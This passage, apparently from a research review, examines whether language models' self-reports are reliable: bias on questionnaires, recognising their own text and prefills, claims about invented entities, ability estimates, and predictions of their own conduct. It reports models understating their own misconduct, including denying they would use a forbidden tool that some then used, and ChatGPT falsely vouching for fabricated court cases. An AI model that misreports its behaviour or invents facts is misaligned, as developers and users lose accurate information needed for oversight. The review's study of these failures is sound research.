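People averaged close to zero. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5, meaning they moved each answer about three quarters of a point towards agreement. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89 percent of the people in the sample, though its difference from the sample was not significant. These items describe the respondent, unlike the contract questions, and the models agreed with too many of them.

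Acquiescence is hard to distinguish from social desirability bias on these questionnaires, because agreeing often produces the more flattering answer. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, varied how many of 100 personality items a model saw at once. With 20 items at a time, GPT-4 described itself as more outgoing, conscientious, open and agreeable, and less neurotic, than when it saw one at a time. The average shift was 1.2 human standard deviations. The researchers attribute this to the model recognising a personality test when it sees a batch of items. Telling the model that it was taking a personality test had a similar effect with a single item.

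They then reversed every item, so that agreeing more would lower GPT-4's scores on the four desirable traits. The scores still moved in the flattering direction, but the average shift shrank to 0.54 standard deviations. Agreement may therefore explain some of the effect, but it cannot explain all of it. The shift may also have shrunk because the reversed items used negations.

More recent work casts doubt on the questionnaires themselves, including *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026). In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used questionnaires. Most models could identify the trait that each item measures, and the stronger ones could also score each answer correctly, including on reversed items. GPT-5's average scoring error was 0.01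 points, where random guessing on a five-point scale would give 1.6. When the researchers asked it to aim for a particular score, it missed by 0.1 points on average.

This shows that GPT-5 can produce a chosen profile when asked, but not that it does so unasked. Still, it makes reversed items from published questionnaires a weaker test for GPT-5 than they were for GPT-3.5. Agreeing with both an item and its opposite still shows a bias, but consistent answers may reflect either a stable view of itself or only an ability to identify which items the test reverses.

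## Asking models whether they wrote a text

In May 2023 an instructor at Texas A&M University-Commerce ran his students' assignments through ChatGPT, which replied that it had written them. He then told a class of graduating seniors that some of them would fail, the local public radio station KETR reported in *ChatGPT episode at A&M-Commerce receives national attention on social media*. The university said in a statement that no student had failed the class or been barred from graduating, contrary to some news stories that seniors had received failing grades and temporarily lost their diplomas. Some students received a temporary grade of "X", for incomplete, while the instructor looked into their work. Several were soon cleared, one admitted using ChatGPT, and several others chose to write a new assignment.

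ChatGPT therefore seems to have answered yes both for students who had used it and for students who had not. It was right about at least one of them, but a program that always answers yes would have been too.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, advises against asking a model whether it wrote a text. It tells teachers in *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?* that answers to "did you write this?" are "random and have no basis in fact". *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, also from OpenAI, more carefully calls such answers "not reliable evidence of authorship". "Random" is probably the wrong word, because in later experiments some models almost always said no and one almost always said yes. Such consistent answers are just as uninformative.

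Authorship is still the cleanest subject on which to test self-reports, because the experimenter knows who wrote each text.

### What a model could go on

Without a memory of other conversations, a model has to infer the author of a pasted essay from the essay itself.

A model might use style as a clue to whether it wrote a text, since it may have learned how assistants like itself tend to write. This requires no special access to itself, because any other model or person who knows the style could do the same.

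Another is probability. A model's own text should consist mostly of tokens that the model considers likely. The usual measure is perplexity, which for a text of T tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × sum of log p(token | everything before it)).

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Low perplexity is an imperfect sign of authorship because a model also predicts famous passages well.

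A third possibility is that, within a single conversation, a model can recognize its own text from the intermediate results it stored while writing. It stores these for every token so far and uses them to produce the next one. They may include what the model was about to write, which would be privileged access, meaning information that an outside observer with the same text would not have. An essay pasted in from elsewhere comes without the results stored when it was written.

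"Did you write this?" is also ambiguous, because "you" could mean the model in this conversation, this version of the model, or any model from the same company. A model that answers "no" about an essay from last week's conversation may be correct under the narrowest reading.

### An internal direction for claiming authorship

In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) tested whether a small model, Llama 3 8B, could tell its own article summaries and passage continuations from those written by people. When shown two versions side by side and asked to pick its own, the model beat chance on all four sets of texts, partly because its own texts were usually longer. After the researchers trimmed all texts to the same length, the model could still tell its writing from human writing, though usually less well, but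 it largely lost the ability to tell its writing from that of other AI models.

They also showed it one text at a time and asked for a yes-or-no answer. It scored 57, 61, 52 and 66 percent on the four sets, where chance is 50, and the 52 was not distinguishable from chance. The untuned version of the model scored between 48 and 50 percent. The researchers counted a success whenever the model gave "yes" a higher probability after its own text than after the human one, even if its answers were wrong. For example, a probability of 4 percent for its own text and 3 percent for the human one counted as a success, although the model would have answered "no" to both. The scores therefore reflect how well the model tells the texts apart, regardless of any lean towards yes or no.

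Perplexity correlated only weakly with the model's judgments about whether it wrote a text, never above 0.16. In most cases, the model would have done better by relying on perplexity alone.

Ackerman and Panickssery then looked for the source of the judgment in the model's internal activity, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. They took 290 pairs of texts that the model had judged correctly and averaged the difference in activity between its own texts and the human ones. After removing the components associated with particular answer words, such as "yes" and "no" or "A" and "B", they had a direction, a pattern they could add to the model's activity or subtract from it. At a suitable strength, adding it in the middle layers made the model claim to have written every text in the test, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them.

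A direction that makes a model answer "I wrote this" might simply make it more likely to agree. To check, the researchers applied it while the model answered an unrelated question about recognising a person's name. Adding the direction at the most effective layer did not make "yes" more likely. Subtracting it at high strength had a modest effect, which they attribute to an overlap between "not me" and other kinds of negation. The direction also worked when they applied it only to the text and not to the answer. So even without a general tendency to agree, this model could claim to have written a stranger's essay if something in the essay moved its activity along that direction.

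### Ten models and one yes-or-no question

A year later, in *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) put the teacher's question to ten larger models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, on subjects such as remote work and renewable energy. Every model then received all 1,000 texts of each length, one at a time, with the question "Did you generate this text?"

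Since each model had written only a tenth of the texts, a model that always answered no would score 90 percent. The average score was 82.1 percent on the short texts and 72.3 percent on the long ones, and no model scored above 90 percent.

To see what these scores mean, let h be the hit rate (the share of its own texts that a model claims) and f the false-alarm rate (the share of other models' texts that it claims). Then

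accuracy = 0.1 × h + 0.9 × (1 − f).

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest score, 11.4 percent on the long texts, or 114 correct answers out of 1,000. If it claimed all 100 of its own texts, it must also have claimed 886 of the 900 texts by others. Its overall yes rate could be lower only if it claimed other models' texts more readily than its own. On the short texts, Gemini mostly answered no to the same question.

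Other models answered more consistently. GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never claimed a text, including their own, while GLM 4.5 claimed nearly half of all the texts. A model that could not recognise its own writing would say yes to its own texts and to other texts at the same rate, and its accuracy would be 90 percent minus 0.8 times that rate. On that assumption, the two average accuracies correspond to saying yes to about 10 percent of the short texts and 22 percent of the long ones. The longer texts mainly led to more false claims, even though they give more evidence of style.

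A model can score below 90 percent and still have real ability to recognise its own writing. For example, a model that claimed 60 percent of its own texts and 15 percent of the others would score 82.5 percent, close to the average on the short texts. Bai and colleagues also report the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's own texts that it claims with the share of its claims that are right. The hypothetical model would have an F1 score of 41 percent. All ten real models scored below 30 percent, and a model that said yes to every text would score 18 percent.

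GPT-5's written reasoning suggests why it was so reluctant to say yes. In one case it leaned towards no because "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". This explanation is a self-report and may not be what produced the answer. But it describes a high threshold for saying yes, which would hide any ability the model had to recognise its own text.

In a second task, models had to pick the author from a list of all ten, so the result didn't depend on how readily they said yes. They were right between 10 and 11 percent of the time, about what guessing would give. At least 94 percent of their picks went to GPT or Claude models, which had written 40 percent of the texts, and only four or five models ever picked themselves. Ignorance of their identity doesn't explain the result, because all but GLM, which called itself Claude half the time, could name their own family when asked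 "Who are you?" In their reasoning, models often treated good writing as a sign of GPT or Claude.

### Why the results differ

Ackerman and Panickssery found some self-recognition and Bai and colleagues found almost none, but the two studies set different tasks. Ackerman and Panickssery had Llama 3 8B tell its own writing from human writing. When the comparison was with other AI models' writing, it too mostly failed once the texts were matched for length. A bias towards answering no also did not affect Llama's score, whereas it raises or lowers Bai's accuracy figures depending on the mix of texts.

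St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested 21 models on several versions of the task. They showed either one text or a pair, and placed the texts either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier turns. In the single-text version, they told the model that it had written half of the texts, and they gave equal weight to its accuracy on its own texts and on those of others. A model that always says yes or always says no therefore scores 50 percent, whereas always saying no would score 90 percent in Bai's test.

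In one study, models tended to claim whichever response they rated highly. When the researchers replaced "Which response is your original output?" with a question about which response was better, the models made much the same choices. Across models, differences in scores on one question accounted for 61 to 89 percent of the differences in scores on the other, depending on the type of text. Models almost always identified their own output when the other response came from a much weaker model, but did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one. If the same holds for essays, a teacher who asks a model whether it wrote a student's essay is most likely to get a false yes when the student writes well.

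Quality does not explain everything, however. The researchers used ratings based on people's votes between models' answers to estimate how each model would do against an author of equal strength. Some models ran both with and without reasoning, and the table counts the two settings separately.

| Where the text appears | Question | Above chance against an equally strong author |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | Which of two is yours? | 21 of 23 |
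| User's message | Is this one yours? | 19 of 23 |
| Model's own turns | Which of two is yours? | 12 of 12 |
| Model's own turns | Is this one yours? | 8 of 12 |

In the last row, all 12 estimates lie within 5 percentage points of chance. Showing a model two texts together, rather than one per turn, gives it twice as much text and a direct comparison, and prevents it from answering "no" to both.

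Training also changes what a model claims. With at most a few hundred examples, St. Amand and colleagues taught models to recognise their own writing, and the skill carried over to formats not used in training. They could also teach a model to claim another model's writing. After learning to claim texts by Qwen, GPT-OSS 20B also ranked Qwen's answers higher when it acted as a judge. Training for other purposes can damage self-recognition. Training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can lead to broad misbehaviour, known as *emergent misalignment*. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that nearly every such training run in the study reduced self-recognition to about chance.

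### Recognising the company but not the version

Recent models are much better at attributing text than those in Bai's experiment. In 2026 the literary magazine Granta asked Claude whether AI had written a prize-winning story, and was mocked for it, much as the Texas instructor had been. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) argues that Granta's approach would have worked just a few months later. In the paper's tests, Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97 percent of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98 percent of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

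Desai and colleagues asked which model wrote a text and required a list of evidence with quotations. They did not ask the model about itself, so their results do not support using the question "Did you write this?" A model also seems to have no special ability to identify its own writing. Given the same texts as Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon did as well, naming the right company for 98 percent of those from the three big companies.

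Claude Fable 5.2, the best of the models tested, correctly named the exact version for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same company. Success depended on how long the model that wrote the text had been public, presumably because people need time to publish texts with that model's name attached. A new model's training data contains few or no texts labelled as its own, so a new Claude model may recognize that a text sounds like Claude without being able to tell whether it wrote the text itself. The three strongest models sometimes even misidentified the company, attributing at least 89 percent of texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude.

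When an AI had rewritten or polished human writing, the strongest models judged the authorship of the prose correctly only 77 to 81 percent of the time. This is a further difficulty for teachers, because many students use AI this way.

### The answer depends on who "you" is

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G., 2026) showed that changing a model's character is enough to change its answer. In its default character as a helpful assistant, Llama 3.1 70B gave an 85 to 88 percent probability that it had written its own one-sentence news summaries. It claimed summaries by its untuned version about as readily, and gave almost no probability that it had written human texts. It also disclaimed well-known passages such as the Declaration of Independence, although they were very easy for it to predict, so it wasn't relying on predictability alone.

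He then had the model write summaries in 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon, and asked it in each character whether it had written them. As the assistant, it gave an average probability of 89 percent for the librarian's summaries and 5 percent for the pirate's. As the pirate, it gave 97 percent for the dragon's, but as the dragon it gave only 30 percent for the pirate's. If "you" means the model, the assistant's denials that it wrote the pirate's summaries were false. They make more sense if "you" means the character the model is playing, because the question is then closer to asking whether the text sounds like that character.

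### Information that does not reach the answer

A classifier trained on a model's internal activity can tell the model's own texts from human ones far better than the model can when asked. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, had four small models summarise BBC news articles in one or two sentences. They fed each model its own summaries and human-written ones, averaged its activity at one layer, and trained a simple classifier on those averages to separate the two.

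The measure of success was the chance that the classifier scores a random summary by the model above a random human one, where guessing gives 50 percent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the result was 99.99 percent when the model was given both the article and the summary, and 99.16 percent when it was given only the summary. Perplexity achieved 99.19 percent with the article but was no better than guessing without it (47.86 percent), because a summary's predictability depends on the article it summarises.

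Llama 3 8B, a similar model, had scored 61 percent on BBC summaries in Ackerman and Panickssery's single-text test, which used a nearly equivalent measure and let the model see the article. Much of the gap may therefore arise because the model doesn't use information present in its activity when it answers. But Ardoin and colleagues trained their classifier on thousands of labelled examples, which the model didn't have when answering. The classifier may also have learned to detect AI writing in general, since humans wrote all the other texts.

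*From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) tested Qwen on 400 texts each from Qwen, ChatGPT and people. Qwen's internal activity distinguished its own texts from the others, but its answers when shown one text at a time did not. The researchers suggest that Qwen loses this information when it converts its internal activity into probabilities for words.

Larger models show a similar gap. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how uncertain five models were about each next token while reading answers to the same 20 questions. Every model was less uncertain when reading its own answers than any other model's. The untuned version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no such difference, so the effect comes from instruction tuning. In this sense, the models reacted to their own writing without being asked whether they had written it.

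### Text placed in the model's own turn

Researchers who test a model's safety often use a prefill, which is text placed in the model's own turn that the model did not generate. For example, they might start a harmful reply to see whether the model continues it. The test is less informative if the model notices the prefill. Prefills also let researchers ask a model whether it wrote a text in a setting where it might have internal traces to draw on.

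G. and Lindsey found that Llama 3.1 70B uses its stored results from earlier text when it reports whether it wrote something. In one example, they asked it to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and started its answer with "Haggis is". They then asked the model whether someone had prefilled the beginning. For five topics, including food and sport, it gave "prefilled" a probability of between 56 and 99 percent. The researchers then replaced the model's stored results for the user's request with those from a different request, such as "Describe haggis". The visible text stayed the same, but the probability fell below 1 percent for four of the topics and to 16 percent for the fifth. Swapping the stored results could also make the model say that an opening it had written freely was prefilled.

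The swap had this effect even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the verdict. The model apparently compared the text with what the request would have led it to say, and did so only when asked. The part of the swap related to uncertainty and surprise had no effect on the verdict. The model's reaction to its own writing and its verdict therefore rely on different mechanisms, which may explain why Ackerman and Panickssery found so little connection between perplexity and claims of authorship. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar check in other models, which compares the text that appeared with the model's earlier intentions.

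In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested how often models recognise that text has been inserted into their side of a conversation. They used harmless preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games, on which a model gave the same answer to seven wordings of the question. They inserted reasoning, an opening sentence or a whole earlier reply that favoured the other option, then asked the model to answer "me" or "not me" when asked whether all of its previous text was its own.

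Claude Opus 4.5 answered "not me" to between 9 and 35 percent of the insertions, depending on the kind, and to none of its untouched replies. Its "not me" was therefore strong evidence of an insertion, but if half the replies contain insertions, its "me" is right only 52 to 61 percent of the time. Four of the eight models almost never detected an insertion. These models reported too few insertions, whereas a model inclined to agree with suggestions should have reported too many, because the question describes a possible attack on the transcript.

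Models commonly default to "not mine" for pasted text and "mine" for text in their own turn. Both are sensible guesses, since users mostly paste other people's writing and a model's turn normally contains only text the model wrote.

The wording of the question changed these results considerably. Opus 4.5 detected fewer insertions when the question did not mention prefill attacks. Under the most favourable conditions, it detected as many as 95 percent of the insertions of reasoning. Models warned in advance that someone might insert text detected more insertions, but also more often denied writing text that was their own. When another model rephrased the insertion without changing its argument, the odds of a "not me" answer rose about fivefold for Opus 4.5 and 23-fold for Claude Haiku 4.5, but did not change for Gemini 3 Flash.

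In long transcripts of programming work, models used cues that have little to do with authorship. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had accidentally added to GPT-5.2's messages, and removing the tags substantially changed Opus 4.5's answers. GPT-5.2 and Gemini models were more likely to claim an attempt as their own if it had succeeded. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports the reverse effect, that models rate an output more favourably when it is presented as their own than when they are told another model produced it.

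Wang and colleagues also tested Opus 4.5 on transcripts in which the assistant had already begun to do something seriously harmful. It correctly denied writing 88 percent of them. But the researchers had no comparable transcripts that Opus 4.5 had written, so they could not tell whether it recognised that the text had been inserted or would disown any misconduct. The second explanation is plausible, because in the programming transcripts Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" to almost everything, including most of its own successful work.

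## Claims of knowledge, ability and conduct checked against performance

A researcher can check a claim of authorship only against a record of who wrote the text. Claims about knowledge, ability and conduct also have implications for what the model will do next, so the researcher can ask first and test the model afterwards. Many of these experiments ask for a percentage or a choice of action instead of a yes or no, but a model that answers "0" when asked how often it would lie has in effect said no.

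### Invented court cases and invented animals

In early 2023 a New York lawyer asked ChatGPT for precedents to support a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca, and six of the decisions he later cited did not exist. According to the record of the case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), he had asked ChatGPT whether one of them, Varghese, was a real case, and it said yes. When he asked for its source, ChatGPT apologised for the confusion and repeated that the case existed. He then asked whether the other cases it had given him were fake. ChatGPT said no and added that he could find them in legal databases. The judge fined the lawyer, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

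ChatGPT answered yes to the first question and no to the second, and both answers were false. Yes-bias cannot explain the pair, because it predicts a yes to the second question as well. Acquiescence bias cannot either, because the second question proposed that the cases were fake and ChatGPT's answer denied it. Both answers supported something ChatGPT had already written. Social desirability bias would produce that pattern, but so would sycophancy, since the lawyer presumably hoped the cases were real, or a simple assumption that the model's own earlier messages are correct. One conversation cannot separate these explanations. The lawyer would have learned more by asking the same question about a case he had made up himself.

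For *HalluLens* (2025), Bang, Ji and colleagues tested 13 models of the 2024 generation on nearly 10,000 invented names. They made 8,000 by recombining parts of the real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, and had language models make up the rest, which were names of businesses, events and products. They asked each model for information, as in "I want to know more about animal Penapis lusitanica", and another model judged whether the reply treated the thing as real. The share of replies that did ranged from 7 percent for the largest Llama 3.1 to 86 percent for Mistral 7B. The requests were worded as if the thing existed, so they probably led to more false claims than "Do you know this animal?" would have.

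A low rate does not by itself show that a model can tell real names from invented ones. Bang and colleagues also asked each model 5,000 short questions drawn from Wikipedia, which the models had presumably seen in training, and counted how often it declined to answer. If an attempt at an answer counts as a yes, the Wikipedia questions supply a hit rate and the foils a false-alarm rate, and the signal detection formulas can then separate sensitivity from lean:

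| Model | Attempted the real questions | Accepted the foils | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 42% | 1.93 | −0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 43% | 7% | 1.31 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 92% | 86% | 0.32 | −1.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 13% | 0.16 | 1.04 |

Llama 3.1 8B looks much better than GPT-4o on the foils alone because it declined nearly everything. It attempted real questions only slightly more often than it accepted foils. GPT-4o distinguished real questions from foils far better but leaned towards answering. The values are rough because the two sets differ in more than whether the subject exists. A Wikipedia question asks for one particular fact, which a model may not know even if the subject is familiar.

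The foils also varied in difficulty. GPT-4o accepted 66 percent of the recombined names but only 19 percent of the brainstormed ones. A recombined Latin name looks like the names of thousands of real but obscure species, so even a careful respondent has little basis for telling whether it is real.

Models carry an internal signal of whether a name is familiar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found components in small Gemma models that became active for sports players, films, cities and songs the models could recall facts about, and other components that became active for names they could not. Strengthening the "known" components led the model to make up facts about unknown people, and strengthening the "unknown" ones led it to decline to answer about people it did know. A model that accepts a foil may therefore hold information about its own ignorance that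 its answer does not reflect, much as classifiers found traces of authorship that models did not report.

Recent models still differ widely in how readily they guess. AA-Omniscience, a test run by the firm Artificial Analysis, asks difficult factual questions and measures how often a model guesses instead of admitting ignorance on those it fails to answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of such questions at its maximum effort setting. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. This is not a yes-or-no test, and it measures only the tendency to guess, so a model that declined every question would score 0.

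### Choosing which tasks to take on

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at giving higher probabilities to the tasks they could solve. The overconfidence resembles a bias towards answering yes, while the ability to rank the tasks corresponds to sensitivity. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and ranked the tasks somewhat better, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

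A second experiment put a price on failure. Each model received nine offers of work in a row, each for one programming task, and for each offer it estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. Success earned $1 and failure cost $1. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model had a 50 percent chance of being able to solve each one. If h is the share of solvable tasks that the model accepts, and f the share of unsolvable ones, then

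expected profit per offer = ½h − ½f.

A model that accepts everything or declines everything makes nothing on average. A model that judged its own ability perfectly would make 50 cents.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its decisions as its failures accumulated, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had become more cautious and was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose. But its estimates fell only a little, and it did not get better at ranking the tasks by how likely it was to succeed. In every model, the average estimate stayed above 50 percent even after nine offers. Barkan and colleagues found that, allowing for risk aversion, the models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated probabilities, so the poor decisions came mainly from the estimates.

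Working on a task did not reliably correct the estimates either. In a third experiment, ten models worked on multi-step software problems and re-estimated their chances of success after each step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four models, all from OpenAI, predicted success significantly better after finishing than after the first step.

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, asked models to choose between solving a problem themselves and delegating it to a stronger system, rather than to give a probability. They tested six families of models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, on 490 mathematics problems, and every model chose to attempt more of them than it got right. Two small Qwen3 models chose to attempt all 722 problems in a programming test and solved 56 and 68 percent.

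A preference for the word "yes" cannot explain these choices, because the models answered by naming one of two actions. But choosing to attempt a problem is not quite the same as claiming to be able to solve it. A model with a 40 percent chance of success might reasonably try if failure carries no penalty. The paid contracts are a better test of claimed ability, because failure had a stated cost.

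Models also sometimes deny an ability they have just claimed. In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) had four models write problems in science, technology, engineering and medicine that they were confident they could solve, then confirm this in a separate step. The researchers made three altered versions of each problem by replacing technical terms with others from the same field, translating the instructions into German, Spanish or French, and changing the numbers by about 15 percent. The models could either solve the altered problem or mark it as infeasible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked 46 percent as infeasible, Mistral Large 58 percent, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 79 percent each.

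Kale and Nadadur conclude that the models had drawn their original confidence from memorised solutions, but the design leaves room for other explanations. The experiment included only problems that a model had already called feasible, so any inconsistency could appear only as a change from yes to no. The final prompt was also new and offered "infeasible" as an answer, and the researchers did not test it on the unaltered problems as a control. Some altered problems may have been unsolvable, since automatically replacing technical terms can break a problem and the researchers checked only a tenth of the samples by hand. The changed answers show that a model's claim that it can solve a problem may not hold for a similar problem presented differently, but they don't show which of the two answers was wrong.

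### Predicting its own conduct

Developers want to know how a model will behave in situations that are too expensive or too rare to stage. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether asking the model helps predict this. They used nine evaluations, which measure, among other things, whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, lies under pressure, breaks an airline's rules for an insistent customer, or resorts to blackmail when its goals are threatened. They ran these on twelve model entries from six companies. Six were small or medium-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

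Each evaluation has several conditions, such as the academic subjects in the test of abandoned answers, where the measured rate is how often the model gives up a correct answer in each subject. The researchers described the situation to the model and asked in how many out of 100 similar situations it would behave that way. They calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates across the conditions. A correlation of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the behaviour, and 0 means no relation. A model that gave the same answer for every condition also scored 0.

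| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, given a description | +0.04 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, given a description | +0.16 |
| Model asked about itself, given its results in other conditions | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 asked about the model, given the same results | +0.28 |
| Model asked about itself, given the exact test items | +0.24 |
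| Model asked about AI agents in general, given the exact test items | +0.28 |
| Other models asked about themselves, given the exact test items | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

When a model was given only a description, its answers about itself barely predicted its behaviour. Seeing the exact items raised the correlation to +0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" instead worked about as well, with a difference within the margin of error. The answers also fitted other models' behaviour (+0.25) almost as closely as the model's own (+0.27). The answers therefore seem to have come from a general idea of how AI assistants behave, and from what the models could work out from the items, rather than from self-knowledge.

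The researchers also had each of the six smaller models predict the accuracy of all six by name. The average correlation was +0.16 when a model predicted its own accuracy and +0.15 when it predicted another's. The other five models all predicted Llama 3.3's accuracy better than Llama 3.3 did.

A model can show self-knowledge only where it behaves differently from other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the variation in a model's behaviour is its own as

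own share = 1 − (r / ceiling)².

Here r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and the ceiling is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given measurement noise. The own share was only about 4 percent for accuracy, because models mostly find the same subjects hard, so failing to show self-knowledge there means little. It was about 97 percent for breaking the airline's rules, where self-reports had a correlation of +0.01 with behaviour. This is limited evidence against self-knowledge, because the test had only seven conditions and the model had to forecast a long conversation.

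The results do not rule out some self-knowledge. When the models saw the exact items, their self-reports slightly improved predictions based on other models' behaviour, with a partial correlation of +0.12. Most of this improvement came from the tests of demographic bias and abandoned answers, and it may reflect a good reading of the items more than self-knowledge. The frontier models' self-reports were not detectably better than the smaller models', but the experiment was too small to exclude a modest advantage.

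### Denying harm and claiming ability

Asking about "you" did change the rates that models predicted. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general when given a description, and 9 points lower when shown the exact items.

The clearest case was an evaluation that puts a model under growing pressure to use a forbidden tool. Every model predicted that it would use the tool 0 percent of the time in every condition. Among the entries that ever used it, the actual rate averaged 42 percent. The prediction was correct for GPT-5.5, with or without reasoning, and for Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning, which never used the tool in these conditions. But because the models that did use it had made the same prediction, the prediction alone could not show which models would avoid the tool.

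Acquiescence bias would have the opposite effect, since these questions suggest that the model misbehaves. Social desirability bias fits better, especially because the shift reversed when a high rate would reflect well on the model. Given only a description, models underestimated their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 8 points. Their estimates for AI agents in general were 15 points below that same accuracy, so naming the model raised the prediction by 7 points.

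Barkan and colleagues, by contrast, found that every model overestimated its ability. One reason may be that their models saw each task. When Blandfort and Pawar's models saw the exact questions, they also overestimated their accuracy, by 7 points. A model asked about a whole subject may allow for hard questions, while most individual questions look answerable. The tasks also differed. Barkan and colleagues used programming tasks, and Blandfort and Pawar used multiple-choice questions.

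Some of the denials may come from ambiguity, since "Would you lie?" can be a request for a forecast or for a statement of policy. In a separate experiment on wording, 72 percent of the models' answers about themselves were exactly 0, compared with 49 percent when the question was about a typical AI assistant. Blandfort and Pawar read the zeros as statements of policy ("I would not") and the other answers as estimates of frequency. A model that states a policy misleads a developer who wants a forecast, but it isn't necessarily hiding anything.

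Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stopped predicting its own misconduct when the question described the misconduct explicitly. One evaluation gives a model more points for choosing an answer it believes is wrong. Given a general description, the model predicted on average that it would choose such an answer 75 percent of the time. When the description said explicitly that this meant picking a wrong answer for points, its average prediction fell to 0.

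The researchers also borrowed methods that survey researchers use to get honest answers about embarrassing subjects. In one, the model saw a list of behaviours and reported only how many it would engage in, so it never had to admit to a particular one. The resulting predictions had an average correlation of 0.00 with behaviour. Another, the randomised response technique, recovered some signal, but only for one model on one evaluation. These methods should have done better if the models had held accurate forecasts but been reluctant to state them. However, the methods cannot rule out that a model misreports consistently.

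A model can give a flattering answer about "you" without knowing anything about itself beyond a name. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked models to pair good and bad words with the names of AI models. GPT-4o, used through OpenAI's developer interface with no instructions telling it which model it was, favoured GPT over Gemini in 53 percent of its pairings, no different from chance. The figure rose to 94 percent when the researchers told it that it was ChatGPT, and fell to 0.2 percent when they told it that it was Gemini. In this task, GPT-4o favoured whichever model it was told it was, even when that was false, though pairing words is very different from predicting misconduct.

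### Training a model to predict itself

Binder, Chua and colleagues had more encouraging results in an earlier study, *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained models to predict simple features of their own replies, such as the second character, without writing the reply first. To test whether a model has privileged access to its own behaviour, they trained a second model on the first one's behaviour and compared how well the two predicted the first one's replies. Llama 3 70B predicted these features of its own replies correctly 48.5 percent of the time, compared with 31.8 percent for GPT-4o trained on Llama's behaviour. After further training changed a model's behaviour, the model could still predict what it would do. The advantage in self-prediction did not extend to more complex tasks.

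Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training on four newer models and also found large gains. On prompt categories held out of training, Llama 3.3 70B improved from 46 to 74 percent and Qwen3 30B from 34 to 70 percent, while always giving the most common answer would have scored about 43 percent. These gains show that models can learn the skill, but they aren't enough to show privileged access, which depends on the comparison with a second model. The same training hardly improved the models' self-reports about conduct, whose correlation with behaviour went from +0.18 to +0.19 for Llama and from +0.13 to +0.20 for Qwen.

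The two studies can both be right because they tested different things. Binder and colleagues asked about one reply to one prompt. The model may already compute something about the reply while processing that prompt, and training would then only have to connect this information to the answer. How often a model lies across many situations may not be represented in its activity while it answers the question, so the answer would have to come from a stored fact about the model that ordinary training doesn't teach. Blandfort and Pawar offer this explanation as a hypothesis and did not look inside the models to test it.

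The studies also used different baselines. Binder and colleagues asked whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model trained on examples of that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar asked whether a developer learns more from a model's answer about itself than from the answer to the same question about AI agents in general, or from the measured behaviour of other models. A model could predict its single replies well enough to pass the first test and still fail the second, which concerns conduct.

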